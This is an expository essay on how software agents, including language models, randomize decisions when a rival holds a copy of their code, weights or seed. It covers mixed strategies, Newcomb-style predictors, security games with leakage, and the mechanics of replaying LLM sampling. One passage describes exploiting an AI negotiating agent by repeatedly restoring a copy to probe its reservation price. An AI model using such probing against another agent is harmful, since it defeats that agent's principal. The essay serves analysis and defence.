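# Randomization by software agents whose random seeds can be reproduced

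## Predictors, mixed strategies and agents that can be copied

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Its standard advice to a player whose opponent might guess the next move is to choose at random. Software agents, programs that act on someone's behalf, can do this too, but they usually get their random numbers from an algorithm that computes them from a starting value called the seed. Anyone who has the program, the seed and the information the agent acted on can rerun the program and get the same choice.

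Suppose a fund uses a trading program to place one large order a day on either of two exchanges, North and South. A rival firm can station its own buyer at one of them. If the rival picks the right exchange, it buys ahead of the order and the fund pays $10,000 more; otherwise the fund pays nothing extra. So the fund's program draws a number between 0 and 1 and sends the order to North if the number is below one half, and to South otherwise. But the rival has licensed the same program from the same vendor. It runs its copy with the day's market data and the seed that the fund's copy will use, and learns which exchange the program will choose before the order goes out. Even if the fund's orders split evenly between the exchanges with no visible pattern, the rival will pick the right exchange every day.

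### Why a player would choose at random

A mixed strategy picks among actions with stated probabilities, while a pure strategy always picks the same action. Suppose the rival has no copy of the fund's program and can study only its past orders. If the fund always goes North, the rival soon notices and the fund loses $10,000 a day. If it goes North 60% of the time, the rival stands at North and costs the fund $6,000 a day on average. If it goes North exactly half the time, the fund loses $5,000 a day on average wherever the rival stands, and the rival can't do better by studying past orders. The rival has to mix as well, or the fund would avoid its favourite exchange. When each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's, the pair is a Nash equilibrium, and in games like this one the only equilibrium is mixed.

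The right probabilities can be surprising, because in a mixed equilibrium they depend on the opponent's payoffs and not on one's own. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested language models on a game that brings this out. With a base prize of $100 and the largest multiplier in the experiment, the payoffs to Row and Column are these:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
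| Row plays Top | $800, $100 | $100, $200 |
| Row plays Bottom | $100, $200 | $200, $100 |

In equilibrium, Row plays Top half the time, even though the $800 looks like a strong reason to favour it. If Row plays Top with probability p, Column earns 100p + 200(1 − p) from Left and 200p + 100(1 − p) from Right, and these are equal only when p is one half. The $800 appears in neither expression, but it does affect Column's mix. Column keeps Row indifferent by playing Left only one time in eight.

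The six models in the experiment did not play this way. When they reasoned before answering, they chose Top in 95 to 99.7% of replies. In an earlier study, 96% of human subjects also chose Top. At the models' rates, a Column player who always chose Right would earn at least $195 on average, compared with $150 in equilibrium. In all 16 of the replies that Foster read from one model, Gemma 4, the model worked out the equilibrium mix but still argued for a single action, in one case writing "But since I have to pick one."

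In a separate task, Foster told the models what probabilities to use, but their choice frequencies still missed the targets by 15.5 to 18.7 percentage points on average. A tool that returned random numbers cut the error to between 0.9 and 3.0 points, which is strong evidence that a language model can carry out a mixed strategy if it uses the tool. In the game, however, some models often did not use it. Even with it available, an opponent who had seen a sample of a model's choices could earn roughly 4 to 14% more than its equilibrium payoff against four of the six models. Foster adds that experience against one such agent could help an opponent exploit others that run on the same model.

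### Newcomb's problem and three decision theories

The rival in the trading example is a predictor, a party that judges in advance what the agent will choose and acts on that judgment. Philosophers have argued about predictors since 1969, when Robert Nozick published a puzzle he credited to the physicist William Newcomb. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the standard version. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that the agent would take both.

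| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. The opaque box is already full or empty, and nothing the agent does now will change that. If the agent thinks the million is there with probability q, taking only the opaque box has an expected value of q × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is. So CDT recommends taking both. Its defenders accept that people who take one box tend to leave richer, but reply that the problem rewards irrationality. They can also grant that it would be rational, before the prediction, to cultivate a disposition to take one box, while denying that taking one box is rational when the time comes.

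Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act that it would be the best news to learn it had performed. Taking one box is good news because the predictor has then probably filled it. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) gives the expected payoffs for a predictor that is right with probability R. One box is worth R × $1,000,000, and two boxes are worth $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000. At 90% accuracy, that is $900,000 against $101,000. The payoffs are equal at R = 0.5005, so EDT favours one box even when the predictor is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

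Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) defined and defended a more recent proposal, functional decision theory (FDT), in *Functional Decision Theory*. Under FDT, an agent should choose as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run. They compare this to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which must give the same answer to the same sum even though neither affects the other. A good predictor contains an accurate model of the agent's procedure, so an FDT agent treats the prediction and its act as two outputs of one calculation, and takes one box because that is the better output for both. EDT also recommends taking one box, but the theories differ when a correlation has nothing to do with prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a lesion that causes both cancer and a love of smoking. EDT, in its simple form, recommends not smoking, because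 smoking would be evidence of the lesion and therefore of cancer. An FDT agent would smoke, since the lesion does not compute anything about its decision.

Discussions of Newcomb's problem usually say little about randomizing. Neal notes that participants typically have no reason to randomize, and Nozick ruled it out by stipulating that anyone who does will find the opaque box empty. Yudkowsky and Soares say only that the link between agent and prediction is weaker, but still present, if the agent is nondeterministic. Randomizing becomes attractive when the predictor is trying to outguess the agent, as the rival trader does, or as the seller does in the Adversarial Offer, a case designed to take money from agents that follow CDT.

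### What changes when the agent is a program

Neal argues that a near-perfect predictor of human participants would have to simulate their thoughts in detail, which is beyond present technology. To simulate a program in the same detail, a predictor can run it a second time on another machine.

In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) list the relevant differences between AI agents and people: one can run many copies of an AI, erase its memory and inspect its source code. They suggest also treating a language model as a program whose output depends on its architecture, weights (the numbers it learned in training), initial prompt and sampling settings. A predictor who has an agent's code and weights and can run them is a copy-holder.

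This gives someone with a copy of an agent powers that no judge of human character has. Suppose a program is negotiating the purchase of a house. A seller with a copy can offer the house at $400,000, watch the copy accept, restore it to its earlier state and try $410,000, and so on until the copy refuses. The seller then opens the real negotiation just below the price the copy refused. The buyer's agent doesn't remember the earlier offers, because they were made to a different copy. A human buyer would remember them and become suspicious after a few.

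Economists and computer scientists have started to study how this affects strategy. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) lists as a key challenge working out whether games between AI agents need new equilibrium concepts. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, model games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other. They find that this can help both players when lack of trust is the only obstacle to cooperation, but leaves both worse off in some other games. Being predictable can therefore benefit an agent. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives a simple example, a program that cooperates if and only if its opponent's source code is identical to its own. Because each can read the other's code, two copies of this program can safely cooperate even in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the game in which each player does better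 by defecting whatever the other does.

### Seeds and replays

A pseudorandom generator is a deterministic algorithm that stretches a short seed into a long sequence that looks random. A toy generator starts with a number from 0 to 15, multiplies it by 5, adds 3, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 16, then repeats these steps on the result. From a seed of 7, the sequence runs 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5. If the trading program goes North on numbers below 8 and South otherwise, its first six orders are North, North, South, South, South, North. These orders look haphazard, but anyone who starts from 7 will get the same six.

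The toy generator is also easy to break, since each number is enough to work out the next. Serious generators make it infeasible to predict later numbers from earlier ones alone, but they depend on the seed staying secret. *DRBG*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a deterministic random bit generator as one that produces its bits from "a secret initial value called a seed," along with other possible inputs. NIST's fuller guidance, *Recommendation for Random Bit Generator (RBG) Constructions* (Barker, Kelsey and colleagues, 2025), defines randomness as unpredictability, which for a deterministic source depends on whether an adversary can break the algorithm. The rival trader has the seed, so it can predict the output without breaking the algorithm.

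A replay runs the agent again with the same code, inputs and seed to obtain the same choice. Programmers record seeds partly so that they can use replays to reproduce and fix faults. A predictor would run the replay before the agent acts. Copying a running agent works as well as having the original seed, because the copy includes the generator's current internal state. The remedy is to reseed the generator with fresh random material. Barker and colleagues explain that someone who knew the old state but does not learn the new material then knows nothing about the new state.

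### What a copy-holder may lack, and what it may learn

Someone with a copy of an agent's code and weights may still be unable to replay its decision, because they may lack its inputs, its seed or the exact computing conditions. The fund's program might act on a client's private instructions, or on a price that arrives a moment before the order, and a copy without that information may choose differently. The computing conditions include the hardware, the software version and the way the server handles several requests at once. They can alter how a long calculation rounds its numbers, and a rounding difference can change which of two nearly tied options is chosen. But these conditions are seldom set up to keep the choice secret, and a determined rival might reproduce them by renting the same machines.

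How much a gap matters depends on what the predictor can still learn. An outcome predictor learns which action the agent's random draw will produce, while a probability predictor learns only the probabilities of the agent's actions. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with rock-paper-scissors. Bob sends a robot that plays each move with probability one third, using an internal random number generator. Alice gains no advantage from learning only the robot's mixed strategy, but she wins every game if she can learn which move the robot will draw.

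In another version of the example, Bob randomizes before sending a robot. He picks at random among one that only plays rock, one that only plays paper and one that only plays scissors, then sends the one he picked. His overall probabilities are unchanged, but Alice now learns the move from either kind of prediction, because the draw took place before she looked and the robot's program contains the result. A fund that flips a real coin in the morning and loads "South" into its program has the same problem if the rival can copy the program at noon.

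A copy-holder who has everything except the seed can usually still become a probability predictor by running the copy many times with seeds of its own choosing and counting the results. If the true probability is one half, a hundred runs typically put the estimate within about five percentage points, and ten thousand runs within about half a point. Withholding the seed therefore keeps the draw secret, provided nobody can guess the seed, but does little to hide the odds. Revealing the odds is harmless in the trading example, because a rival who knows only that the program goes North half the time is back to costing the fund $5,000 a day. A predictor that rewards or punishes the agent for its odds is harder to deal with, because it doesn't need to know the draw.

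To know whether its random choice protects it, the fund has to know which of three things must stay hidden (the inputs, the seed or the computing conditions) and whether the predictor acts on the draw or on the probabilities. It cannot find this out by checking that its orders look random.

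## What a random choice is worth against different predictors

The fund's daily order is a form of matching pennies, a two-player game in which each player secretly turns a coin to heads or tails. Suppose the agent wins 1 if the coins differ and loses 1 if they match, and the predictor gets the opposite. The agent's payoffs are these:

| | Predictor plays heads | Predictor plays tails |
|---|---|---|
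| Agent plays heads | −1 | +1 |
| Agent plays tails | +1 | −1 |

If the agent plays heads with probability p, its average payoff is (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p when the predictor plays heads, and 2p − 1 when the predictor plays tails. A predictor who knows p can therefore always limit the agent's average payoff to −|2p − 1|. This is −1 for an agent that always plays heads, −0.2 for one that plays heads 60% of the time, and 0 for one that plays each side half the time.

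An agent's guaranteed value is the highest average payoff it can be sure of, whatever the opponent does. Against a probability predictor, this value is 0, which the agent gets by mixing evenly. The value is also 0 against an opponent who knows nothing. Mixing evenly still guarantees 0, and the agent can't guarantee more because the opponent may also be flipping a fair coin, which would make every strategy average 0. Against an outcome predictor, the value is −1 because the predictor matches the agent's coin every time, whatever p is.

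Suppose the predictor recovers the draw with probability q and otherwise knows only the probabilities, as the rival would if it got the fund's seed on some days but not others. The agent's payoff is −1 in the rounds where the draw is recovered and averages −|2p − 1| in the rest, so its overall average is −q − (1 − q)|2p − 1|. The even mix is still best and gives an average payoff of −q, which for the fund is an average cost of $5,000 × (1 + q) a day. If the rival gets the seed one day in five, a fund that mixes evenly loses an average of $6,000 a day. It would lose the same amount to a rival with no seed who had noticed that the fund goes North 60% of the time.

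A predictor of this kind guesses right in (1 + q)/2 of all rounds, so q is 0.8 for a predictor that is right 90% of the time and 0.2 for one that is right 60% of the time.

### Leaked bits and missing bits

*Playing Games with Bounded Entropy* (Valizadeh and Gohari, 2017) studies a long series of rounds in which a player's only source of randomness is one coin flip per round, and each flip leaks to the opponent with probability α. It proves that with a fair coin, the most the player can secure is (1 − α)/2 per round when a win pays 1 and a loss pays 0. On the scale used here that is −α, so even the best use of a leaky coin does no better than the earlier figure of −q. The player can secure this without knowing which flips leaked.

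An agent can reduce its losses by combining several coin flips into each choice. For example, it could flip ten coins and play heads if the number of heads is even. A predictor who misses one of the ten flips learns nothing about the choice. If each flip leaks independently half the time, all ten leak together about once in a thousand choices, and the average loss falls from 0.5 to about 0.001. This doesn't help a program that computes all ten flips from one seed, because anyone with the seed can compute them too. A stolen seed also exposes every later draw until the program reseeds, so the losses are consecutive.

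Having too few random bits also puts a player at a disadvantage, at least in principle. In *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, Budinich and Fortnow (2011) showed that if a player has only (1 − γ)n random bits for n rounds, an opponent can win at least γ per round on average. A player with 900 bits for 1,000 rounds would therefore lose an average of at least 0.1 per round to such an opponent. The opponent lists every sequence of plays that the player's program could produce, one for each setting of the bits, and in each round predicts the move that comes next in most of the sequences not yet ruled out. If the sequences mostly agree, the opponent probably wins the round. If they split evenly, the player's move rules out half of them. In this example the list begins with 2 to the power of 900 entries, too many for any real opponent to work through. Pseudorandom generators depend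 on limits of this kind.

### Why publishing the probabilities costs nothing

In matching pennies, the agent's value is the same whether or not the opponent knows its probabilities. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that this holds in every finite two-player zero-sum game, meaning a game in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Write u for the agent's expected payoff, σ and τ for mixed strategies of the agent and the opponent, and a and b for their single actions. The minimax theorem, as Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, presents it, is then:

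max over σ of (min over b of u(σ, b)) = min over τ of (max over a of u(a, τ))

On the left side of the equation, the agent reveals its mix first and the opponent picks the most damaging reply. On the right side, the opponent reveals its mix first and the agent picks the best reply. The order matters when players choose single actions. In matching pennies, whoever shows a coin first loses, so the agent gets −1 by going first and +1 by going second. With mixed strategies, both sides equal 0.

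In a zero-sum game, an agent that plays its best mix can publish its probabilities, and even its source code, without lowering its guaranteed value, as long as the draw stays secret. Publishing may still be unwise, because an opponent who reads the probabilities may avoid mistakes that would have earned the agent more than its guarantee. The guarantee also doesn't protect an agent that mixes badly, as Foster's language models did without a random-number tool. In matching pennies, an agent whose probabilities are off by 15 percentage points, slightly less than theirs were, loses an average of 0.3 per round to an opponent who knows about the error.

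### Committing to a mix in games that are not zero-sum

When the players' interests partly overlap, an agent may gain from letting the other side see its probabilities. Conitzer gives this example, with Row's payoff listed first:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Row plays Bottom | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the players choose at the same time, Row does better with Top whatever Column does. Column expects this and plays Left, so each gets 1. If Row can instead commit to Bottom in a way that Column can see and Row can't take back, Column replies with Right and Row gets 2.

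Row can do still better by committing to a mix. If it plays Bottom with probability d, Column expects 1 − d from Left and d from Right, so Right is a best reply once d reaches one half. Row's payoff is then 3(1 − d) + 2d = 3 − d, which is highest at d = one half, where Row gets 2.5. Column is indifferent at that point, but Row can make it strictly prefer Right by playing Bottom 51% of the time, for a payoff of 2.49.

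Game theorists call the player who commits the Stackelberg leader, after the economist who modelled a firm that sets its output before its competitor does. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, compared what a player can get in equilibrium as leader and when both players move at once, and found that leading is never a disadvantage in this sense. The basic reason is that a leader can always announce the mix it would have played anyway. In 2006, Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm began the study of how to compute the best commitment. One method takes each possible reply in turn, finds the leader's best mix among those that make this reply optimal for the follower, and keeps the best of the results. In the example, the leader's best payoff is 1 if the follower's reply is Left and 2.5 if it is Right.

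This assumes that Column sees the mix but not the draw. If Column sees the draw, it answers Top with Left and Bottom with Right, so the even mix earns Row only 1.5, less than the 2 it would get from always playing Bottom. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the general reason in *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks*. When the follower sees the draw, the leader's expected payoff is an average of what it would get by committing to each action, and an average can't exceed the best of them.

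If the leak is partial and Column recovers the draw with probability q, the even mix earns Row 1.5q + 2.5(1 − q) = 2.5 − q, while always playing Bottom earns 2 whatever q is. Row should therefore randomize if q is below one half and always play Bottom if it is above.

| What the other player learns | Agent's value in matching pennies | Row's payoff in Conitzer's game |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 |
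| The probabilities | 0 | 2.5 |
| The draw | −1 | 2 |
| The draw with probability q, otherwise the probabilities | −q | 2.5 − q or 2, whichever is larger |

In Conitzer's game, if Row's commitment is firm, Row does better even against a rival that can read the draw than against one that can read nothing. The same is true of trust games, in which an agent gains by showing that it will cooperate.

### Security patrols

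Police and security agencies use these ideas when they have too few patrols to cover every target. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes ARMOR, a program that Los Angeles International Airport began using in August 2007 to randomize road checkpoints and the routes of dog patrols inside the terminals. The program treats the police as the Stackelberg leader. An attacker who watches the airport for weeks can work out how often each road has a checkpoint, but should not be able to predict where tomorrow's checkpoints will be.

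In *Security Games with Information Leakage* (2015), Xu, Jiang and colleagues pointed out that the systems then in use all assumed that the attacker learned nothing about the day's deployment. In practice, an insider might reveal part of it, or an attacker approaching a target might see whether it is guarded. Their example has two patrols and four targets. If the attacker strikes target 1 or 2, the defender gains 1 if a patrol is there and loses 2 if not. At targets 3 and 4, the defender gains 2 if a patrol is there and loses 1 if not. Without a leak, the defender's best plan covers targets 1 and 2 two-thirds of the time each and targets 3 and 4 one-third of the time each, which gives an average payoff of 0 wherever the attacker strikes.

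Suppose the attacker can see whether target 1 has a patrol. If the defender always sends its patrols to either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4, that one observation reveals the whole deployment. When target 1 has a patrol, the attacker strikes 3 or 4 and the defender loses 1. When it doesn't, the attacker strikes target 1 and the defender loses 2. The defender's average loss is 4/3. A plan that covers each target just as often but varies the pairs reduces the average loss to 8/9.

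The best plan loses only 1/3. It always keeps one patrol at target 1 and sends the other to target 2 with probability 5/9, or to targets 3 and 4 with probability 2/9 each. The attacker's observation is now worthless, because target 1 has a patrol every day. Like Row when q is high, Xu and colleagues' defender stops randomizing where the opponent can see the result and randomizes only the part that stays hidden. Without leakage, the best plan is easy to compute, but Xu and colleagues showed that a key step in the standard method becomes NP-hard if the leak could come from any of the targets, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. If only a few particular targets can leak, as in the example, there is a fast algorithm for that step.

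### Three adversaries for online algorithms

Computer scientists reached a parallel result while studying online algorithms, which must respond to each request before they see the next. One example is paging, which manages a computer's cache, a small, fast memory that holds a fixed number of pages of data. A fault occurs when a program requests a page that is not in the cache. The computer then has to fetch that page and, if the cache is full, evict another. A paging algorithm's competitive ratio compares its number of faults, in the worst case, with the fewest possible if all the requests were known in advance.

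How much randomness helps depends on who writes the list. Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues (1994), in *On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms*, distinguished three adversaries, all of whom know the algorithm:

| Adversary | How it chooses the requests | How it serves them itself, for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | Writes the whole list before the algorithm makes any move | At the lowest possible cost for the full list |
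| Adaptive online | Chooses each request after seeing the algorithm's earlier answers | Answers each request at once, before the algorithm does |
| Adaptive offline | Chooses each request after seeing the algorithm's earlier answers | At the lowest possible cost, with hindsight |

If a cache has 100 slots and a program uses 101 pages, at least one page is always missing from the cache. When the algorithm is deterministic, even an oblivious adversary can work out which page will be missing at each step and request it, so the algorithm faults on every request. Someone who knew all the requests in advance would always evict the page whose next request was furthest away, and would fault at most once in 100 requests. For any deterministic algorithm, the worst-case ratio between these two fault counts is therefore at least 100.

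A randomized algorithm can reduce the ratio to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 5.19, against the oblivious adversary, who no longer knows which page is missing. To see where this comes from, suppose the adversary requests pages uniformly at random. Any online algorithm then faults once in 101 requests on average. Starting from any one page, it takes an average of 101 × 5.19, or about 524, requests for the other 100 to come up. Someone with the list of requests could evict the page that will come up last and fault only once in that time, while the online algorithm faults an average of 524/101 = 5.19 times.

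Randomization loses this advantage against the adaptive offline adversary. Ben-David and colleagues proved that if a randomized algorithm achieves some ratio against every such adversary, a deterministic algorithm exists that achieves it too. Their proof treats the problem as a game in which the adversary wins if it pushes the algorithm's cost above what the ratio allows. Suppose the adversary had a strategy that won against every deterministic algorithm. A randomized algorithm is a random choice among deterministic ones, so the same strategy would beat it on average, which contradicts the assumption that it achieves the ratio. The adversary has no winning strategy, so every request has some answer that still leaves the adversary without one. An algorithm that always gives such an answer is deterministic and meets the ratio. The proof shows only that this algorithm exists, and in some games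 no computer program can implement it.

Randomizing can even do harm against an adaptive offline adversary. Ben-David and colleagues report that an algorithm that evicts a page at random has a ratio of 100 against adaptive online adversaries, but that an adaptive offline adversary can force the ratio up to about 519 (100 × 5.19). With the best deterministic algorithm, it would have been at most 100.

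The adaptive adversaries see what the algorithm has already done but do not foresee its coin flips. This information would be useless in matching pennies, where earlier flips have no bearing on the next one, but in paging, earlier evictions determine which page is missing now. An agent whose random choices leave visible traces, such as a half-filled order or a position it has to unwind, can therefore lose much of the benefit of randomizing even if its seed is safe. If the seed is not safe, the adversary can compute every eviction in advance, without watching the algorithm, and write its list accordingly, and the ratio goes back to at least 100.

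## How a language model's random choice is made and replayed

Suppose the fund uses a language model to make its daily decision. The model takes the market data as input and outputs "North" or "South". The rival has a copy of the model and wants to know the answer before the order goes out. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Most of the computing goes into scoring every token that could come next, and this step involves no deliberate randomness. A short piece of code called the sampler then introduces randomness when it picks the token.

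### One draw, step by step

The score that the model gives a token is its logit. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, describe how software turns logits into a choice. It divides them by the temperature, a setting that makes the choice more or less random, and applies the softmax function, which produces probabilities that add up to 1. If token i has logit zᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is:

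pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / (sum over all tokens j of exp(zⱼ/T))

If only North and South have any real chance, and North's logit is higher by 0.847, then at a temperature of 1 North gets a probability of 0.7 and South 0.3. At a temperature of 0.5, North's probability rises to 0.84, and at 2 it falls to 0.60. At a temperature of 0, the software takes the token with the highest logit, so it always picks North.

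Many systems also filter out unlikely tokens. A top-k filter keeps only the k tokens with the highest logits. A top-p filter keeps the smallest set of the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. These filters stop a model from occasionally writing nonsense, but they can also distort a mixed strategy. If the fund wants South 3% of the time and the model gives it that probability, a top-p setting of 0.95 removes South because North alone has a probability of 97%.

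The sampler then needs random numbers. A pseudorandom generator computes them from the seed and the token's position in the text, so each token gets its own. Rinberg and colleagues describe two common ways to use them. The inverse-transform method, which Ollama and Hugging Face's software use, puts the tokens in a fixed order and draws one number u between 0 and 1. It picks the first token at which the running total of the probabilities exceeds u:

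choose the smallest t for which p₁ + p₂ + … + pₜ > u

With North listed first, any u below 0.7 gives North and anything higher gives South.

The Gumbel-max method, which the inference engine vLLM uses, draws a separate noise value g for every token and adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability. The highest total wins:

choose the t with the largest ln pₜ + gₜ

Suppose the seed produces noise of 0.10 for North and 1.20 for South. North's total is ln 0.7 + 0.10, or about −0.26, and South's is ln 0.3 + 1.20, or about 0.00. South is chosen because its total is higher, even though North was more than twice as likely. Anyone who repeats the calculation with the same seed will also get South.

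The noise follows the Gumbel distribution, which makes each token win as often as its probability requires. The software can generate it by drawing a uniform number u between 0 and 1 and computing g = −ln(−ln u). The quantity −ln u behaves like the waiting time, in minutes, for a clock that rings at random once per minute on average. Picking the token with the largest ln p + g is the same as dividing each token's waiting time by its probability p and picking the shortest. If the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, this is a race between clocks that ring 0.7 and 0.3 times per minute on average, and the slower one rings first 30% of the time.

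The result depends on the temperature as well as the seed. The Gumbel-max rule can also be written as picking the largest zₜ + T × gₜ, where the temperature T scales the noise. South starts 0.847 behind North and gains T × 1.10 on it from the noise, so South wins only if the temperature is above 0.77. A rival who has the right seed but assumes a temperature of 0.7 would wrongly predict North.

A model that reasons in writing before it answers makes hundreds of these draws. By the time it reaches the last word, the reasoning may have left only one sensible answer. In that case an earlier draw decided the answer, perhaps at a word with no obvious connection to either exchange, and a replay has to reproduce that draw as well.

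### What a replay has to match

| What must match | How it can differ |
|---|---|
| Model weights | The copy stores them with fewer bits to save memory |
| Prompt | The service adds hidden instructions or formats the message differently |
| Seed | The agent's software picks a new one for each request |
| Generator state | The generator has already produced numbers for earlier tokens or requests |
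| Sampler code and settings | The copy uses another sampling method, temperature or filter |
| Numerical conditions | The copy runs on another type of chip, or on a server with a different load |

Most of these are pieces of information that a rival either has or lacks. Numerical conditions differ because even the fund may not know them and they can change from minute to minute.

Their effect is easiest to see at temperature 0, where the seed plays no part and a model should in theory always give the same answer to the same prompt. Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines in September 2025, reports a test in which Qwen3-235B, a large open model, answered the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, writing 1,000 tokens each time. It produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All of them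 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City".

The differences begin with rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,230 and rounds the result, 1,234, back to 1,230. Adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. If the machine adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,230 + 8 rounds to 1,240.

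Identical requests to a language model can produce different calculated results, usually because the load on the server varies. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and their code divides long sums among a graphics chip's many cores in different ways depending on the size of the batch. A user can't predict the batch size, because it depends on what everyone else is sending. Thinking Machines showed that the cause is usually not the common explanation, that the cores finish their parts of a sum in an unpredictable order. The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one chip, gave exactly the same result every time, and a language model's calculations normally contain no step where the finishing order matters.

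The remedy is to add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines wrote code that does this for the three operations that involve long sums, which are normalization, matrix multiplication and attention (the step in which the model relates each token to earlier ones). Attention was the hardest. The usual code splits a long text into however many equal pieces will keep the chip busy, so 1,000 tokens might become four pieces of 250. The new code fixes the size of the pieces, so 1,000 tokens always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With this batch-invariant code, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical.

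The batch-invariant code was slower than vLLM's default code. On a smaller model, a job that took 26 seconds with the default code took 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention step, about 60% more than the default. Thinking Machines attributes much of the slowdown to unoptimized code, so the gap could narrow. The company released its batch-invariant code with an example that runs on vLLM. Identical output is guaranteed only for repeated runs on the same hardware and software, because a different chip can still round differently.

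### How closely a replay with the right seed matches

In *DiFR* (2025), Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues measured how well replays work when the hardware and software differ. They wanted customers to be able to check that a provider, a company that runs models for others, uses the model it advertises. In their method, Token-DiFR, the provider generates a text with an agreed seed. A verifier feeds the prompt and the finished text through its own copy of the model in a single pass, recreates the noise from the seed, and checks at each position whether its copy would have picked the same token.

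They tested three open models on 2,000 prompts, with up to 512 tokens of output for each, and report that over 98% of tokens matched. Their detailed results show what happens when one thing at a time differs from the verifier's setup:

| What differed | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99% | 99% | about 100% |
| Type of chip | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Inference software, with the same sampling rule | 99% | 99% | 95% |
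| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 92% | 92% | 93% |
| Seed | 76% | 79% | 85% |

Even with the wrong seed (last row), about four tokens in five matched, because most tokens in ordinary text are close to certain. After "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918," almost any seed will give "in". A match rate of 98% would be weak evidence of a replay's value if all the matches were of this kind, but the right seed also reproduces nearly all of the uncertain tokens. For Llama, it cut the mismatches from 24% to about 1%. When an agent chooses at random between two exchanges, its choice is an uncertain token, so it depends on the seed.

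The largest of the three models was the most sensitive to a change of chip or software, and the 98% figure doesn't hold for it when either changes. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. Karvonen and colleagues note that in such models a token's route can also depend on which other requests are in the batch.

Some services further complicate replay by using speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model accepts or replaces them. Karvonen and colleagues did not test this, but they suggest that a verifier would need both models and a record of how the service arrived at each token.

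### From matching tokens to predicting a decision

A verifier works from the provider's finished text. If its copy of the model would have picked a different token, it records a mismatch and continues from the provider's token. A rival trying to predict an answer has no finished text, so its copy must continue from its own tokens, and a single mismatch can make the rest of its prediction differ from the provider's text.

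If each token matches with 98% probability, independently of the others, the first 100 tokens all match about 13% of the time (0.98 to the power of 100). At 99% per token the figure is 37%, and at 95% it is 0.6%. Long replays will often diverge from the original, even though real mismatches are probably not independent, since they occur where two tokens are nearly tied and some passages contain more near-ties than others.

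The rival needs only the decision, though, and two chains of reasoning can use different words and still end in "South". In the Feynman test, two runs picked at random would have matched in full less than 8% of the time, but someone guessing that the text would give "Queens" as the birthplace would have been right in 99.2% of the runs. Neither Thinking Machines nor Karvonen and colleagues measured how often separate replays of an agent's reasoning reach the same decision. That presumably depends on how strongly the inputs favor one answer, and when an agent is trying to randomize, its inputs favor neither option.

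Drift has little effect when the model answers immediately with one word. Suppose the model gives North and South equal probabilities, and a difference in rounding shifts the gap between their logits by 0.05. This changes the winner only if the option hurt by the shift was ahead by less than 0.05 after the noise was added, which happens in about 1.25% of draws. A rival with the seed would still predict the order correctly 98.75% of the time, and the fund would lose an average of $9,875 a day instead of $10,000.

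Numerical noise therefore gives the fund little protection against prediction. The noise is small, and the fund can't choose its size. It may depend on how many other people are using the same server, and a rival can run its copy at several batch sizes and go with the most common answer. The server's operator can also remove the noise without telling the fund, and has reasons to do so that are unrelated to prediction. Thinking Machines, for example, was interested in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts. In one experiment, small numerical differences between the code that generated the attempts and the code that trained the model on them made training collapse partway through unless the researchers corrected for the differences. When the two gave identical results, training went smoothly without a correction.

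### Seeds and hosted models

A rival who knows which model the fund uses may still find it hard to reproduce the fund's setup. vLLM lets the caller set a seed for each request. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a hosted model can be replayed this way only if the provider accepts a seed from the customer and discloses how it turns the seed into noise. They recommend that providers of open models agree on a standard method, which would make the models' choices easier to audit but also easier for an adversary to predict.

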